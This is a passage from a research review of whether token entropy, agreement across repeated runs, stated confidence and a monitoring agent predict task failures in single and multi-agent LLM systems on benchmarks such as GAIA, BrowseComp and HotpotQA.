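This is less of a reversal than it seems. The estimate comes from inverse probability weighting, which had already given a small positive effect (+0.056) for the five smaller models. Total entropy also grows with length, so the result may partly mean that longer reasoning helps. For Qwen3-14B, high values of the other first-round entropy measures among the best predictors were still associated with failure, as was high peak entropy over the whole run (estimated effect −0.151).

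It is also unclear how well entropy predicts failure at this size. Using only measurements from the group, the classifier was right on 83.2% of runs. Always predicting success would have been about as accurate, because the classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that between about 79% and 87% of the runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues also built groups from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Low entropy in the first round was still associated with success, but so was higher total entropy in the second round. Group accuracy was highest when the model's entropy working alone was near zero, fell as entropy rose, and then partly recovered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning inverts the role of entropy, but they compared this model with LLaMA and Qwen3 models,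 not with Qwen2.5-7B before the training. The difference may therefore come from Qwen2.5-7B itself rather than the training. Higher second-round entropy was also associated with success in the ordinary LLaMA models.

A clearer reversal appears in single agents that research difficult questions on the web. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table shows how well average token entropy over a complete run predicted failure.

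| AUROC of average token entropy | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, an alarm that fires on high average entropy would do worse than guessing on all three benchmarks. The direction of the signal also depends on how entropy is summarized. On BrowseComp, the entropy of the model's most uncertain step had an AUROC of 0.75, twice that of its average entropy.

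A fixed entropy threshold is harder to correct when the direction of the link between entropy and accuracy changes than when only the scale of entropy changes. If a new model has higher entropy overall, an operator can reset the threshold without knowing any right answers, for example by flagging the top 20% of runs. If the direction has changed, that rule flags the runs most likely to succeed, and the operator can detect the mistake only by testing questions with known answers. Where accuracy falls and then recovers as entropy rises, no single threshold works well. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, higher peak entropy in the final answer was still associated with lower accuracy, but it can't be measured early enough to stop the run.

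### When tools fail

Zhao and colleagues ran six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. Each agent worked in a loop of up to ten steps, in which it reasoned, called a tool such as web search or a Python interpreter, and read the result. The best combination, a hybrid group of Qwen3-14B agents, answered 40 questions (24.2%) correctly, three more than a single Qwen3-14B agent.

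Three entropy measures contributed most to predicting whether a run would succeed: first-round dispersion, the average entropy of tool calls, and the average entropy of the agents' initial reasoning step. High values of all three predicted failure. The dispersion measure is an upper quartile taken over the agents, so it may again reflect the agents' uncertainty more than the differences between them.

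Entropy differed as early as the first tool-call decision, averaging about 0.057 in runs that failed and 0.029 in runs that succeeded. But these averages pool strong and weak models. The three larger Qwen3 models scored between 8% and 24%, depending on the architecture, and the other three models between 1% and 9%, so a measure that only identified the weak models would also predict failure. An operator usually runs one model and needs to know which of its answers are wrong, so a comparison within each model would be more useful.

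The causal analysis found only one direct cause of correctness on GAIA, the share of first-round tool calls that succeeded, with an estimated effect of +0.068. An entropy measure from the first round had a small indirect effect (−0.019) through dispersion in the second round.

Differences between models could explain part of the tool result too. LLaMA-3.2-3B's tool calls failed 82% of the time, compared with 13% for Qwen3-8B. The weaker models often wrote calls in an invalid format, so the tool never ran. When the stronger models' calls failed, the tool had usually run but returned an error or nothing useful. Even so, failed calls are a convenient warning sign because they appear in the log as they happen, and counting them requires neither token probabilities nor a second agent.

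The gap between architectures was much larger on FinanceAgent, whose questions require figures from company filings. All the agents ran Qwen3-4B. A single agent and a sequential group each scored 40%, a centralized group 22%, a hybrid group 12% and a debate group 2%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of coordinating tool use, but that seems insufficient to explain the debate score. If three agents were each right 40% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right on 35% of questions. A fault in how the program compared answers is at least as plausible, and another of their tests shows signs of one. On GSM8K, individual runs were right 88.6% of the time, but a majority vote over three runs scored only 31.5%. If the program had correctly identified matching answers, the vote would have scored at least about 83%.

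Whatever the cause of the low debate score, any measure that distinguishes debates from single agents will appear to predict failure on FinanceAgent, because architecture was among the strongest predictors of success there.

High entropy in the first reasoning step was also a sign of failure on this benchmark. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this step alone provides most of the first-round signal, based on a correlation of −0.75 between the step's entropy and its contribution to the classifier's prediction. That correlation measures the direction and consistency of the effect, but not its size. Even a tiny effect could give a correlation of −1 if it were perfectly consistent.

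On FinanceAgent, the causal analysis identified only one direct cause, an upper-quartile measure of the agents' highest token entropies in the first round, with an estimated effect of −0.197. This also does not measure spread between agents.

### Running one agent several times

An operator can also measure disagreement by running one agent several times on the same question. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, 8,000 runs in total. At each step the agent could search for documents, read one or give its answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs, measured how spread out the answers were, and tested whether these measures predicted a wrong majority answer.

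| Model | Accuracy of one run | Best AUROC | Wrong majority answers with at most two action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.62 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 0.69 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 0.71 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 0.78 | 32% |

Disagreement between a model's runs predicted its errors less well when the model was more accurate. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible. Claude tended to act the same way on every run even when it was wrong, so most of its errors came with little variation. If stronger models are generally more consistent, an alarm based on their disagreement will miss more of their mistakes. The AUROCs are somewhat inflated, because Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model.

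Question difficulty accounts for part of the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models. With difficulty held fixed, the correlation was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude.

Early disagreement was much less informative than disagreement at the end. The divergence at the second step that Mehta emphasises occurred mainly in Llama, whose runs had diverged by then on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer would be right with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also traced 60% of the divergence between runs of tool-calling agents to the first two steps. But Mehta's results suggest that early divergence is weak evidence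 of a wrong answer, since different searches can lead to the same fact.

Agreement on the final answer works better as a rule for accepting answers. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but the rule left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though its action sequences predicted its errors well. Its runs probably often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, so an operator who compared only the answers would have missed those errors.

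No study seems to have tested whether several agents predict failure on tool-using tasks better than the same number of runs of one agent. Identical copies that can't see each other's work would add no information beyond repeated runs. A different model might catch some of Claude's consistent errors, given what Hamidieh and colleagues found for factual questions. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tool calls and compare their AUROCs using answers the agents gave before seeing each other's work.

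Repeated runs are not always possible. An agent can safely search a fixed set of documents three times, but one that sends emails would send them three times. If the agent edits a shared database, each run also changes what the next one finds, so the runs are no longer independent.

### Agents with different roles and models with hidden probabilities

When agents have different jobs, they produce no common answer to compare. An operator could instead run the whole group several times and compare its final outputs, but this takes several times as much compute. Comparing the exact wording would not work, because repeated runs in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* produced identical text less than 5% of the time, even when they had called the same tools in the same order. The operator would have to compare something more stable, such as a number in the answer or the result of a test on the code.

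Another option is to monitor the agent that assigns the work. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, studied orchestrators that decide which of seven other agents should act next. When they classified failures in four systems by hand, the orchestrator's planning and routing errors accounted for 67.7% of them. Their main measure is the entropy of the orchestrator's choice, which can reach 2.81 bits with seven agents. They describe how this entropy changes over time with the curve

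H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term represents uncertainty that rises and falls as the orchestrator works out the task, with swings that fade over time. The second represents uncertainty that grows with context length, and H₀ is a constant baseline.

Zhu and colleagues fit this curve to each model, so it does not predict whether a particular task will fail. They argue that a low β goes with better orchestration, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β of six models (0.87) and DeepSeek-V3.1 the highest (1.37). Claude got 61% of individual steps right and DeepSeek 43%, but they completed almost the same share of tasks (29.3% and 29.7%). The curve also has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover only six steps, so a close fit only weakly supports the theory behind it.

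The entropy of the orchestrator's choice might still be a useful warning of failure. Researchers could test this by recording the entropy at an early step of each task and calculating its AUROC for predicting task failure. An operator without access to token probabilities could estimate the entropy by sampling the orchestrator's choice many times from the same point and counting how often each option appears.

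This would help with closed models, for which exact token entropy is unavailable. Their operators can also compare action sequences, count tool errors or prompt the model for a confidence rating.

### Long tasks and frontier models

Uncertainty measured early in a long task has so far predicted the outcome poorly. Li, Yu and colleagues tested agents that could make up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence, from 0 to 100, with each call. Confidence at the last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every entropy measure averaged 0.60 or less, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70. Of the runs with confidence below 80 at the halfway point, 68% failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

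The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs included an explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. An agent's low confidence in a search it later drops has little to do with its final answer. The main prompt asked whether the current step would find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. This wording may also have mattered, although asking one model about the final answer gave the same pattern. A live alarm would face a further problem, because a run's halfway point is known only after the run ends.

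Early warnings worked better on TerminalBench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 across the three models tested. Commands can change files and settings, so early choices constrain later ones, and the agents changed direction less often.

Disagreement between complete runs also predicted failure on the research tasks. The share of distinct answers over eight runs had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 for the two models tested. The final confidence from a single run was a better predictor on both BrowseComp benchmarks and took an eighth of the computation, but disagreement did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

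Stated confidence is unreliable in some settings. In Mehta's experiments its AUROC was 0.48 to 0.55, well below that of disagreement, and *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found it insufficient for detecting failures in long tasks that included a retail setting. Tasks, models and prompts differed across studies, so an operator would need to test both signals on the intended task.

A second agent may be more useful as a monitor than as another voter. In an experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 read the unfinished record of a GLM-4.7 agent working on BrowseComp and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the task, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the working agent's own confidence, and it stayed higher until the final step. This was a small demonstration with one pair of models.

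By early December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether disagreement or entropy dispersion within a group of the strongest current models predicts failure on long tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues tested large open models, but only one agent at a time. Mehta tested closed models that were about a year old by that date, and predicted failure only on short research questions. On 50 coding tasks, Mehta measured how consistent the models were but not whether inconsistency predicted which tasks would fail. Existing benchmarks offer little help, because very few check whether agents signal uncertainty about decisions that are likely to fail (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).
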